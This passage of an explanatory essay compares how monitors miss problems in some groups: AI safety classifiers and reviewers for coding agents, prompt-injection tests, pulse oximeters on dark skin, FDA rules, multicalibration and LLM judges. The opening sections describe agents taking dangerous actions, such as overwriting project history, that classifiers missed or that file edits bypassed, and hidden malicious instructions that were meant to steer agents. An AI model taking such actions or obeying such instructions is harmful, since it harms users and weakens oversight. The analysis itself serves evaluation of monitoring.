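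These figures distinguish kinds of danger, which is useful to an overseer, but they don't give separate miss rates for different kinds of work, programming languages or users' languages. Anthropic had only 52 real actions, too few to divide much further. If they were split into four groups of 13, a group with no misses could still have a true miss rate of about 20%.

In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, it might treat an instruction to clean up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Misses may therefore be more common when instructions are vague, and users might learn more from a test set divided by how specific the instructions were than from one divided by programming language.

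Outside tests can cover what a developer leaves out. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a test of 128 ambiguous requests to manage software systems. Auto mode's check reportedly missed 81% of the dangerous actions, partly because file edits bypassed the classifier. This account is secondhand and the cases were deliberately difficult, so the figure needs confirmation.

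Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which hid malicious instructions in material that coding agents would read. With the automated check on, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models. If the attacks were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the true success rate at about 0.4%, but they were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios. If runs of the same scenario usually have the same result, the evidence is closer to 72 independent attacks, and the limit is about 4%.

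We can learn even less from this result about the check itself, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models without it, leaving almost nothing to stop. OpenAI's automated reviewer had a harder test with GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on that model succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with the reviewer, which suggests that the reviewer let through about three in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published these figures.

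OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* reports a combined score for monitors of written reasoning across its whole set of tests. A monitor that guesses at random would get 0.25. The score is useful for comparing monitors, but it can't be converted into a miss rate. A score of 0.72 could come from a 10% miss rate with a 20% false alarm rate, or from a 28% miss rate with no false alarms. Correcting a reported rate requires separate figures for misses and false alarms.

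OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra compares scores for particular kinds of behavior, such as destructive actions. Google DeepMind went further by publishing separate miss rates on short and long prompts for its probes that detect cyberattacks.

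## How medical monitors are tested group by group

Before a company can sell a new pulse oximeter for medical use in the United States, it normally has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from a controlled desaturation study, in which healthy volunteers breathe less and less oxygen while researchers compare the oximeter's readings with samples of arterial blood. Because the researchers produce the low oxygen themselves, they know when it occurred and can collect as many cases as they need from each group. Testing an AI monitor by planting dangerous commands has the same advantage.

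### Laboratory volunteers and hospital patients

Manufacturers use desaturation studies to build an oximeter's look-up table and later to test the finished device. The FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) recommends that they test the device on different people. Testing it on the same volunteers would make it look more accurate than it is, because the table already fits them.

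During the test, researchers lower each volunteer's arterial oxygen saturation to about 70%. As they do, they draw blood samples and record the oximeter's reading at the same moment. A CO-oximeter, a laboratory instrument that shines light of many wavelengths through the blood sample, measures the reference value. The error is the difference between the oximeter's reading and the reference value.

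Hospital studies seldom produce data as clean as studies of healthy volunteers do. But they include sick patients with a faint pulse, in whom oximeters work worst, whereas volunteers usually have good blood flow in their fingers.

Michael Lipnick of the University of California, San Francisco, and his colleagues reviewed the FDA's draft pulse oximetry guidelines in JAMA. They write that testers often warm volunteers' hands, which brings more blood to the fingers and strengthens the signal (edited version in Medical Brief, *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*). This may help explain why manufacturers' results differ from those of independent laboratories and hospitals.

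Warming might also hide an effect of skin tone, because a device might work on dark skin or cold fingers alone but fail when a patient has both. In its draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to report the strength of the pulse signal but doesn't forbid warming, which Lipnick and colleagues call a major missed opportunity. Their laboratory runs desaturation studies, so they know the practice well, though they also have a stake in how regulators define a good study.

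Lipnick and colleagues don't think hospital trials are an easy alternative, because patients with stable low oxygen are rare in well-equipped hospitals. The EXAKT researchers needed 24 intensive care units and more than two years to recruit 903 patients. Lipnick's group would prefer laboratory studies that imitate hospital conditions more closely.

### How one error figure hides a group's misses

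Under the FDA's 2013 guidance, a manufacturer could test an oximeter on as few as ten healthy adults. At least two of them, or 15% of the group if that was more, had to have "darkly pigmented" skin, a term that testers could interpret as they liked. A device passed if its root-mean-square error was no more than 3 percentage points, or 3.5 for ear clips and sensors that measure reflected light.

This figure combines systematic error and scatter. In the earlier example, a systematic error of 1.5 points too high raised it only from 2.5 to 2.9. Both values are below 3, so the device would pass either way, even though the systematic error more than doubles its miss rate at a true saturation of 91%.

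Combining all ten volunteers in one figure hides even larger errors. Suppose a device has no systematic error for eight volunteers with lighter skin and reads b points too high for two with darker skin. If each volunteer supplies the same number of readings and the scatter is 2.5 points for everyone, then

accuracy root mean square = √(2.5² + 0.2 × b²)

The last column of the table gives the miss rate for patients with darker skin and a true saturation of 91%, when staff act on readings of 94% or below.

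| Systematic error in darker skin | Accuracy root mean square, all ten volunteers | Miss rate, darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 11.5% |
| 1.5 points | 2.59 | 27.4% |
| 3 points | 2.84 | 50.0% |
| 3.5 points | 2.95 | 57.9% |

All four devices pass, including the one that misses more than half of these patients.

Many oximeters fail even this standard in independent tests. *Bias in measuring blood oxygen in patients with dark skin* (Abrams, 2025), a comment to the FDA from the consumer group Public Citizen, summarizes UCSF's tests of 33 products, 13 of which failed the 2013 accuracy standard. The products' root mean square errors ranged from 1.4 to 7.75 points and their prices from $10 to $5,999, but error and price were only weakly related. These figures don't separate errors related to skin tone from other errors, so they can't show which devices were worse for people with dark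 skin.

Public documents often don't show whether an oximeter was tested on people with dark skin. Ferryman and colleagues audited the summaries that accompany FDA clearances of oximeters and reported in JAMA that only 25% of those since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin color. A manufacturer may have tested people with dark skin without mentioning it in the summary, so the audit doesn't prove that three quarters ignored the guidance to include them. But a hospital comparing devices would usually have been unable to find out whether a manufacturer had done so.

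### The FDA's 2025 draft

The FDA warned patients and doctors in 2021 that skin pigmentation could affect the accuracy of oximeters. In 2022, its outside advisers concluded that differences in performance put patients with dark skin at greater risk and recommended a stricter limit on the root mean square error. The attorneys general of 25 states wrote to the agency in November 2023 to demand urgent action. The FDA published its draft guidance in January 2025.

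| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | At least 10 | At least 150 |
| Volunteers with dark skin | Two or 15%, whichever is more | At least 25% |
| Measure of skin tone | Tester's judgment | Monk Skin Tone scale and individual typology angle |
| Accuracy root mean square | Up to 3 points (3.5 for some sensors) | Below 3 points, including the upper end of its 95% confidence interval |
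| Difference in systematic error by skin tone | No limit | Below 3.5 points at saturations of 70–85% and below 1.5 points above 85% |

The Monk Skin Tone scale is a chart of ten shades that a tester compares with the volunteer's forehead. The FDA groups the shades as 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10 and recommends that each group contain at least a quarter of the volunteers. Testers would also measure the individual typology angle, the objective measure of skin color used in EXAKT, on the forehead and at the spot where the sensor's light enters the skin. At least half of the volunteers in the darkest group should have an angle of −50° or lower on the forehead.

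The study should produce at least 3,000 pairs of readings, with an average of 20 to 24 per person. At least 30% of the pairs should fall in each of three ranges of arterial saturation (70–80%, 80–90% and 90–100%), so a manufacturer can't fill the data with readings at high saturations, where oximeters are most accurate.

Three thousand pairs from 150 people contain less information than 3,000 pairs from 3,000 people, because an oximeter that reads too high on someone once will probably do so again. If every pair were independent, the device with a root mean square of 2.9 would have a confidence interval with an upper end of about 2.99, and it would just pass. With repeated readings from the same people, the interval would be wider and the device would probably fail. The new rule is therefore stricter than its unchanged limit of 3 for finger clips suggests.

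A device must also pass two tests of equal performance. In the first, testers calculate its average error for each of the three Monk groups and compare the groups in pairs. In the second, they estimate how much the average error changes over 100 degrees of the individual typology angle, roughly the full range of human skin color. In both tests, the confidence interval must lie within the limits in the table's last row.

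The FDA recommends that manufacturers include every volunteer and every attempted pair in the analysis, so that failed readings count too, and report how many pairs were incomplete. In the emergency-department study described earlier, the signal was unstable about three times as often in dark-skinned patients. A company that dropped unstable readings would therefore remove more of the difficult cases from dark-skinned patients than from others.

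### What the limits would still allow

Martin, Doidge and colleagues, who ran the EXAKT study, argue that the FDA's limit on the difference between skin tones is too loose. They found that differences in average readings of 0.6 to 1.5 points accompanied large differences in missed cases. Most of that range is below the FDA's limit of 1.5 points for saturations above 85%.

Requiring the confidence interval to stay under 1.5 points makes the limit stricter, but not by enough to answer the objection. Suppose a device's average error varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the study has 50 volunteers in each group. The measured difference between two groups must then be below about 1.1 points. A real difference of 1.1 points would raise the miss rate in the earlier example from 11.5% to 22.4%.

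The limit of 3.5 points at lower saturations allows larger gaps among sicker patients. Under the same assumptions, a device with a real difference of 3 points would pass more often than not. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 84%, the scatter is 2.5 points and staff act on any reading of 88% or below. Staff would miss 5.5% of such patients with a device that has no systematic error, and 34.5% with one that reads 3 points too high. The FDA had a practical reason to be more lenient at lower saturations, because oximeters are less accurate there. However, Lipnick and colleagues write that the cut-offs are based largely on assumptions and preliminary data from one or two oximeters.

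None of the FDA's three criteria is a miss rate, but manufacturers could estimate one from the same study by counting how often the device showed more than 94% in each skin-tone group when arterial saturation was between 88% and 92%. If 50 volunteers each supplied 20 pairs of readings, spread evenly over saturations from 70% to 100%, about 130 of the 1,000 pairs would fall in that range. That is perhaps just enough to detect the difference between 11.5% and 27.4%, but too few to detect smaller differences.

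Under the proposed labeling, a device that passed could carry a statement that it performs comparably across a wide variety of skin tones, with some details of the study. The label would not give a miss rate. Abrams proposes stating the average difference in accuracy between volunteers with very light and very dark skin, along with the number of people and paired measurements. Buyers could then tell a device with a difference of 0.2 points from one with a difference of 1, but doctors would still have to work out what that difference meant for patients.

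In a sample warning, the FDA explains that a reading of 90% may mean an arterial saturation of 87% to 93%. If errors follow a normal distribution, a device with no systematic error and a root-mean-square error of 3 points is wrong by more than 3 points in about one reading in three, though the range is easy to mistake for a guarantee. Abrams points out that the sample warnings mention skin tone only after more routine information. He doubts that many clinicians will read them, as do Lipnick and colleagues.

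### The cost of larger studies

Lipnick and colleagues consider the draft a significant improvement but warn that studies of 150 people could have harmful side effects. Few laboratories can run these studies, so perhaps only one or two manufacturers could get them done soon, and others might leave the market. The large companies might test new models instead of the ones hospitals already own, which would force hospitals to buy expensive replacements. Buyers might pay more for a newly cleared device that is no better than the old one. Higher prices could also leave some patients without an oximeter, particularly in poorer countries.

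UCSF's results make this warning more serious, because several cheap devices performed as well as expensive ones, and the makers of cheap devices may be the least able to pay for a large study. But ten volunteers were clearly too few, and nobody would be better off with cheap devices of unknown accuracy.

The number of volunteers a study needs depends on the device. If its average error varies between people with a standard deviation of σ and the real difference between two skin-tone groups is d, the number needed in each group is approximately

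n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (1.5 − d)²

With this number, a study has an 80% chance of showing that the difference is below 1.5 points. If σ is 1 and d is zero, about seven people per group are enough. If d is 0.75, the number rises to 28, and if σ also rises to 1.5, it becomes 63, or 189 people in three groups. A single minimum of 150 is therefore more than the best devices need and too low for some mediocre ones. Lipnick and colleagues want the FDA to explain more clearly when a manufacturer can use an adaptive study, which adjusts the number of volunteers as results come in. The draft mentions this option but gives no smaller minimum.

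They also criticize the draft for being too lenient about who counts as dark-skinned. Only half of the darkest group has to meet the objective cut-off, and that group can be a quarter of the volunteers, so as few as 12.5% of the total might have objectively dark skin, or 19 people in a study of 150. Having so few would widen the confidence interval and make the test harder to pass, so it would not automatically help a bad device. The greater danger is that an estimate based mostly on lighter volunteers could understate an error that rises steeply only in the darkest skin.

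### Oximeters that nobody has to test

The draft covers medical oximeters, including those sold over the counter, but not products sold for sport, aviation or general wellness, which the FDA doesn't review before they go on sale. Undark (2025) notes that stores and websites often sell these unreviewed products over the counter, and that people aren't supposed to use them for clinical decisions. Someone with a cough may not know this, and the reading looks the same as one from a medical oximeter.

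The FDA recommends that packages of medical oximeters prominently state their medical purpose. Lipnick and colleagues propose putting the clearance date on the device, with a code that links to its test results, because owners may keep an oximeter for years after throwing away the box.

The boundary is also unclear when one product supplies data to another. A watch might measure blood oxygen as a wellness feature and pass the result to medical software that warns of sleep apnea. The FDA writes that its recommendations may help in reviewing such combinations, but it doesn't say that the watch's sensor must pass the skin-tone tests.

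### Rules and products in 2026

The draft was still not final in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA made it a second-tier priority for the next 12 months, meaning the agency will publish it if resources permit. The final version would not bind manufacturers, though ignoring it could make clearance harder to get and might expose a company to lawsuits.

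The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has already updated its oximeter standard, publishing *Medical electrical equipment* (2026) in April 2026. The new edition lowers the maximum allowed root mean square error and requires more volunteers with a wider range of skin tones. It also requires manufacturers to determine "differential bias", a measure of how strongly each person's average error depends on a factor such as pigmentation. The FDA's draft relies heavily on the previous edition, from 2017, so the agency will have to decide how much of the new one to adopt.

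Some manufacturers already advertise equal performance. In June, Medtronic (2026) announced FDA clearance for an oximetry system that it says gives more consistent readings across skin tones. In July, Philips (2026) announced clearance for a finger clip with a root mean square error of 1.6 points in desaturation studies, which the company compares with an ISO level of 3. Philips also says that accuracy varied by less than 0.5% between light and dark skin at saturations of 85% to 100%.

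These are the companies' own claims. The 0.5% figure also excludes saturations below 85%, where skin tone usually matters most. A difference under half a point is small if "accuracy" means average error, but if it means root mean square error, there could be a larger gap in average error. With a scatter of 1.5 points, a device with no systematic error has a root mean square error of 1.5, and one that reads 1.2 points too high on average has a root mean square error of 1.9. The difference is only 0.4, but the miss rate at a true saturation of 91% rises from 2.3% to 11.5%.

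### Testing AI tools in hospitals

Researchers cannot give volunteers pneumonia, so AI tools that read X-rays or predict illness have no equivalent of the desaturation study. Developers instead test them on patients' records, which are subject to selective checking. The results may not apply in a hospital with different patients, scanners or practices, so each hospital has reason to test a tool on its own patients.

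Many hospitals that use predictive models don't test them for bias. Nong and colleagues (2025) analyzed a 2023 survey of American hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models, including AI. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested them for bias. The hospitals reported this themselves, and a "yes" to the question about bias could mean anything from a careful study to a brief look at a chart.

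Even a careful hospital may have too few cases to measure a tool's miss rate for a small group. If a finding appears in one of every 200 X-rays, 50,000 X-rays contain about 250 examples, and a group that makes up 5% of patients accounts for about 12 of them. If the tool caught all 12, its true miss rate for that group could still be as high as 22%. Hospitals could get more useful results by pooling their cases, if they label them the same way.

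American rules don't set a maximum gap in performance between groups for these tools. FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, recommends reporting performance for subgroups of patients. Taylor lists finishing that guidance among the agency's top priorities for the coming year, ahead of the oximeter guidance. In January 2026, the FDA also updated its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. Such guidance describes the agency's thinking and creates no legally enforceable duties, according to *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

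Starting in May 2025, a 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. But a monitor can miss more problems in one group without using any of those traits. An oximeter has no setting for race, and an X-ray model may receive only the image, so a hospital that checked only for tools with such inputs would overlook both.

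## Recalibrating a monitor for each group or task

A hospital or company that finds its monitor misses problems more often for some groups or tasks than for others can often reduce the difference without replacing the monitor. Staff can respond differently to the same reading depending on the group or task, or engineers can correct the reading before anyone sees it.

### Shifting the threshold

The simplest fix is to set a different threshold for the group with more misses. In the earlier oximeter example, staff act on any reading of 94% or below, readings scatter by 2.5 points, and the device reads 1.5 points too high on darker skin. At a true saturation of 91%, staff miss 27.4% of patients with darker skin and 11.5% of those with lighter skin. Raising the threshold to 95.5% for patients with darker skin offsets the device's error and lowers their miss rate to 11.5%. Their false alarm rate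 at a healthy saturation of 96% rises from 8.1% to 21.2%, the same as for patients with lighter skin.

Recalibration works this well only if the readings scatter equally in both groups. The table also includes a device whose readings scatter by 3.5 points on darker skin, perhaps because the signal is weaker.

| Scatter on darker skin | Threshold | Miss rate at 91% | False alarm rate at 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
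| 2.5 points | 94% | 27.4% | 8.1% |
| 2.5 points | 95.5% | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| 3.5 points | 95.5% | 19.6% | 28.4% |
| 3.5 points | 96.7% | 11.5% | 41.0% |

With the larger scatter, staff have to move the threshold to 96.7% to match the miss rate for lighter skin, and they then act on two in five healthy patients. Recalibration removes systematic error, but it can't add information the reading lacks. The EXAKT oximeters probably had both systematic error and larger scatter. A separate threshold for Igbo would help even less with the AI models that treated harmful and harmless Igbo requests almost alike.

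A shift also has to suit the particular device. The EXAKT models' readings differed by 0.6 to 1.5 points between dark and light skin. If a hospital applied the 1.5-point shift to a device that reads only 0.6 points too high, the miss rate would be 5.9% but the false alarm rate would be 33%. Oximeters also display only whole numbers, so staff would have to choose a threshold of 95% or 96%, with miss rates of roughly 16% or 8% in the example. Since the error grows as oxygen falls, a shift that is correct near 91% will be too small for a patient at 80%.

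Fitting a threshold for a group takes many cases of low oxygen, and auditors have to find them without relying on the monitor's alarms. If a hospital has 20 patients with low oxygen from one group and sets the threshold so that the monitor misses two of them, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. With 200 patients and 20 misses, the range narrows to about 7% to 15%.

Doctors proposed group-specific oximeter targets long before the pandemic. In a 1990 study of patients on ventilators, which Al-Halawani and colleagues include in their review, Jubran and Tobin suggested adjusting oxygen to keep the reading at 92% in White patients and 95% in Black patients. The 3-point difference is twice the average error in the example above, which is understandable because the targets are meant to protect nearly everyone from low oxygen, not just correct the average error.

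### Multicalibration

Setting a separate threshold for each group works for two or three groups, but not for many groups that overlap. A hospital risk score may be wrong for older women, for recent immigrants with diabetes, and for many other groups, and a single patient who belongs to three of them can't be assessed against three different thresholds.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration. It starts with a list of groups, which may overlap. Take any group on the list and any score, and look at the group's members who received that score. Their average true risk must be within a small tolerance, α, of the score. (The formal definition exempts up to a share α of each group, since some scores will have too few people to check.)

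Suppose a risk score gives each of 1,000 people a 10% chance of a heart attack, and 100 of them have one. The score is calibrated overall. But 800 of the people are in a group with a true rate of 6%, or 48 heart attacks, and the other 200 are in a group with a rate of 26%, or 52 heart attacks. The score is too high for the larger group and far too low for the smaller one.

The method for correcting such scores is a loop:

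1. Look for a group and a range of scores in which the average score differs from the true rate by more than the tolerance.
2. Shift the scores of everyone in that group and range by the difference.
3. Repeat until no group on the list has such a range.

In the example, the first shifts move the larger group's scores to 6% and the smaller group's to 26%. If the list also includes people over 75, the loop continues.

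| | People | Heart attacks | True rate | Score after first shifts | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller group, over 75 | 100 | 36 | 36% | 26% | 36% |
| Smaller group, 75 or under | 100 | 16 | 16% | 26% | 16% |
| Larger group, over 75 | 200 | 24 | 12% | 6% | 12% |
| Larger group, 75 or under | 600 | 24 | 4% | 6% | 4% |

The people over 75 now scored at 26% have a true rate of 36%, so their scores go up by 10 points. That leaves only younger people at 26% in the smaller group. Their true rate is 16%, so their scores then go down by 10 points. The same happens in the larger group. A single pass isn't enough because correcting the scores for one group can miscalibrate them for another.

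The loop has to end because every shift brings the scores closer to the truth. If n people have scores that are too low by d on average, raising all of them by d reduces the total squared distance between scores and true risks by n × d². The first shifts above reduce it by 800 × 0.04² + 200 × 0.16² = 6.4. The total can't fall below zero, so the number of shifts is limited. For the same reason, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues could prove that multicalibration causes almost no loss of accuracy, whereas some other fairness rules require a less accurate score.

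In practice, the loop uses estimates from a sample of people whose outcomes are known. The number of known outcomes required by the researchers' proof grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles it. But halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45, and halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by nearly 3. These are upper limits, and real data may require far fewer outcomes, but small groups are still the hardest to protect.

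Multicalibration has two other limits. It corrects scores toward the recorded outcomes, so it would not have fixed the hospital score that used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness. A calibrated score also may not be useful. If 5% of the messages in some language are harmful and a monitor can't distinguish them from the harmless ones, its multicalibrated score for each message would be 5%. An overseer would at least know that the score didn't help her judge that particular message.

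### Heart disease, fractures and Meta's production models

Barda, Yona and colleagues adapted the method to medicine in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (2021). They used the records of more than a million Israeli patients to test two common risk scores, one for heart attacks and strokes and one for bone fractures. Both were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many groups defined by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, economic status and immigration history. After recalibration, the variance between groups in the ratio of predicted to observed risk fell by 98.8% for the first score and 94.3% for the second, which means the standard deviation fell by about 89% and 76%. The study used past records and did not test whether doctors made better decisions with the recalibrated scores.

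Few companies used multicalibration, partly because somebody had to list the groups. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta runs on hundreds of models. Engineers supply only features, such as a user's age and country, and the program looks for the groups. It fits a series of small decision trees, each of which splits people by their features and corrects the errors that the earlier trees left. Because the original score is one of the features, a branch can pick out a group within a range of scores, such as adults in one country with scores above 0.7. The program then repeats the procedure on the corrected scores until tests on held-back data show no further improvement. If the first round makes the scores worse, it keeps the original ones.

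On 11 public data sets, MCGrad reduced the calibration error in the worst group by an average of 56%, compared with 1.4% for the original loop. On a short list of named groups, a rival method that was given the list achieved an average reduction of 51%, compared with 54% for MCGrad. A company that already knows which groups matter may therefore gain little from the automatic search.

Meta also ran live tests on 27 models already corrected with Platt scaling, a standard method that adjusts all scores with one formula. MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of them. On a second platform, it reduced overall calibration error in 86% of 120 models. In the median model, that error fell by 54%, but a measure of how well the scores ranked real positives above others improved by only 0.3%. As the oximeter example suggests, recalibration corrects scores much more than it improves their ability to distinguish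 cases.

Meta's figures for its own products combine all users, so they don't show what happened in the worst-served groups. The evidence on groups comes from the public data. Some models got worse after the correction, and Tax and colleagues attribute most of these cases to engineers setting up the training and test data incorrectly. They also warn that MCGrad can do harm when the population changes after it is fitted.

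### Correcting LLM judges

An LLM judge can give a confidence score with each verdict, and an overseer may use that score to decide what to reread. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) notes that judges tend to be overconfident. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compared eight families of language models in more than 100 languages and found that calibration differed systematically between English and other languages.

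*Beyond the Final Layer* suggests one reason calibration varies by language, and a remedy that goes further than shifting the scores. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers usually calculate its confidence from the last one. Training on mostly English text has shaped that layer, while earlier layers may represent meaning in a way that depends less on the language. The researchers therefore chose the layers separately for each language. If an earlier layer contains information that the last one has lost, this method could recover some of it, which shifting the final score cannot do.

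*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies MCGrad to judges that choose the better of two answers. It treats three well-known biases as calibration errors in particular groups. A judge may be too confident in the first answer, the longer answer, or an answer from its own family of models. MCGrad learns from comparisons in which people had stated their preference, using the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ, without the three biases being specified.

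The researchers tested a judge built on Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, on five data sets. In the median data set, the calibration error in the worst group fell by about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Methods designed for particular biases reduced it by at most 36%, 22% and 31%, respectively. Adding explicit group labels, such as "the first answer is longer", cut the remaining error for length by 32% on average, so labelling known groups is still worthwhile.

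The judge also became more accurate, by 4.6 percentage points on average. Recalibration can change a verdict when it moves the confidence across 50%. Suppose that in one kind of comparison the judge is 60% confident in the longer answer, but people prefer that answer only 45% of the time. Recalibration lowers the confidence to 45%, so the judge now picks the shorter answer.

The results were weakest where data were scarce. On a set of 73,900 comparisons about safety, the remaining error for position was 2.8%. On a set of only 709, it was 13.4%, and naming the groups reduced it only to 12.5%. Part of that error is chance, because even a perfectly calibrated judge would show some error in so small a sample. The method also treats people's preferences as the truth, so if voters liked long answers for their length, a judge calibrated to their votes would share the bias.

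A correction fitted on one task may not suit another. Suppose that when a judge states 80% confidence, it is right 70% of the time on English customer complaints and 50% of the time on Hindi legal questions. A correction learned from the complaints would lower 80% to 70%, which is still 20 points too high for the legal questions. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) fits a correction to a judge's confidence in one domain and tests it in another. Earlier work mostly measured how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy within a single domain.

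### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Engineers can also correct a monitor by attaching a range to each reading, wide enough to contain the true value in, say, 90% of cases. Conformal prediction finds the width without assuming that errors follow a normal distribution. Suppose a hospital has 99 pairs of oximeter and arterial readings from patients with darker skin. It sorts them by the size of the error and takes the 90th smallest, perhaps 4.8 points. If the next patient comes from the same population, a range of ±4.8 points around the reading has at least a 90% chance of containing the true saturation. To make this hold in every group, the hospital does the calculation separately for each. If it used one width for everyone and nine in ten patients had lighter skin, the device in the earlier example would need about ±4.2 points to reach 90% overall, but that range would contain the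 true value for only about 85% of patients with darker skin. A nurse can see from a wider range that a reading of 95% is less certain for one patient than for another. However, the guarantee is an average over the whole group and can fail for its sickest members. For a yes-or-no monitor, the method gives "fine", "problem" or both, and when it gives both, the overseer needs to look for herself. Researchers have begun to build such ranges for the ratings of LLM judges, according to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*.

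### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

When real problems are more common in one group than in another, recalibrating a monitor generally cannot both make its readings mean the same thing in every group and give every group the same miss and false alarm rates.

The table compares two groups of 1,000 cases, with real problems in 10% of group A and 30% of group B. In the first pair of columns, half of the alarms are correct in each group, and "fine" reports are wrong at the same rate in both. In the second pair, the monitor has the same miss rate and false-alarm rate in both groups.

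| | Equal meaning: A | Equal meaning: B | Equal error rates: A | Equal error rates: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms that are right | 50% | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| "Fine" reports that are wrong | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.6% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 3.3% | 20% | 20% |
| False alarm rate | 8.9% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 8.9% |

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula behind such figures. If p is the share of cases that are real problems, called the base rate, and v is the share of alarms that are right, then

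false alarm rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × (1 − miss rate)

If v and the miss rate are the same in two groups but p is not, the false alarm rates must differ.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that don't have a threshold. They ask for three things: calibration within each group, the same average score for real problems in both groups, and the same average score for harmless cases in both groups. Call the average score of real problems y and that of harmless cases x. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate, so

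p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which means that p ÷ (1 − p) = x ÷ (1 − y)

If a monitor's scores are calibrated in both groups, and average x for harmless cases and y for real problems in each, then both groups must have the same base rate, p = x / (1 − y + x). For example, if real problems average 60% and harmless cases 20%, the scores can be calibrated only for a group with a base rate of one third. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 0 and y is 1 and the formula no longer determines p. Approximate versions of the three conditions (calibration, equal averages for harmless cases, and equal averages for real problems) conflict in the same way, and the conflict applies to human judgment as much as to software.

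These proofs came out of an argument about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news organization ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been labeled high risk. Defenders of the score replied that it was well calibrated for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If, in each group, 60% of those labeled high risk reoffended and 30% of reoffenders were not labeled high risk, the formula would give false alarm rates of 49% for Black defendants and 30% for White defendants.

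Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that calibration is sometimes clearly a better choice than equal error rates. Tay-Sachs disease, for example, is rare in general but more common among Ashkenazi Jews. A genetic test that lowered its risk estimates for Ashkenazi patients to equalize false alarms would give them worse information. The researchers accept, however, that equal error rates can be a deliberate way to counteract past discrimination.

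If a monitor is recalibrated so that its readings mean the same thing in each group, an overseer can treat "fine" the same way for everyone, which people tend to do anyway. However, harmless cases in group B then set off an alarm more than four times as often as those in group A. If the monitor is recalibrated to have equal error rates instead, a person with a real problem has the same chance of detection in either group. But a "fine" report is then wrong 3.6 times as often in group B, and the overseer has to know this or she will check too little there.

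None of this justifies using an oximeter that reads too high on darker skin. Two patients with a true saturation of 91% have the same problem, and the device can give them the same reading whatever the base rates in their groups. A perfect sensor would remove the difference in error between groups.

### Should a correction use race?

Hospitals usually have a patient's recorded race but no measurement of skin tone, so the quickest correction for an oximeter would be a different threshold for each race. Millions of oximeters are already in use and better ones will take years to reach every ward, but hospitals could change the threshold without buying anything.

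But race is a crude guide to skin tone. Suppose a device reads 2.5 points too high for half of the patients recorded as Black and 0.5 points too high for the other half, with the same scatter of 2.5 points as before. The average error is 1.5 points, so the hospital raises the threshold for all patients recorded as Black from 94% to 95.5%.

| Error for this half of the patients | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | False alarm rate after |
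|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points too high | 42.1% | 21.2% | 11.5% |
| 0.5 points too high | 15.9% | 5.5% | 34.5% |

The new threshold is a crude correction, but it cuts the average miss rate from 29% to 13%. Patients with the larger error still have nearly four times the miss rate of the others, and the others get three times as many false alarms. A South Asian patient with equally dark skin would get no correction, so the device would still miss that patient's low oxygen 42.1% of the time.

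Some researchers who document the error reject this remedy. Ali Azarbarzin, first author of the sleep apnea study that Healthcare in Europe reported, said his group was "not suggesting different diagnostic thresholds based on race" and wanted measurements that are accurate for all patients. A constant shift wouldn't help in sleep studies, since doctors count falls in oxygen and the shift wouldn't change the size of those falls.

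Al-Halawani and colleagues recommend measuring skin pigmentation objectively and using computer models to predict how an oximeter's calibration should change with skin color. Two patients with the same skin tone would then get the same correction, whatever their recorded race. Someone would still have to fit the correction for each model of oximeter.

A hospital could also raise the threshold for everyone, which would avoid sorting patients. In the example, a threshold of 95.5% would lower the miss rate for patients with lighter skin from 11.5% to 3.6%, but raise their false alarm rate from 21.2% to 42.1%. *Oxygen saturation targets for adults with acute hypoxemia* describes a similar choice for a trial in Kenya, Malawi and Rwanda. The researchers provisionally chose a target of 90–94% for all patients and oximeters with better evidence across skin tones. They suggest that hospitals whose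 devices perform poorly or are little studied may want a higher range. Higher targets use more oxygen, which matters where supplies are short.

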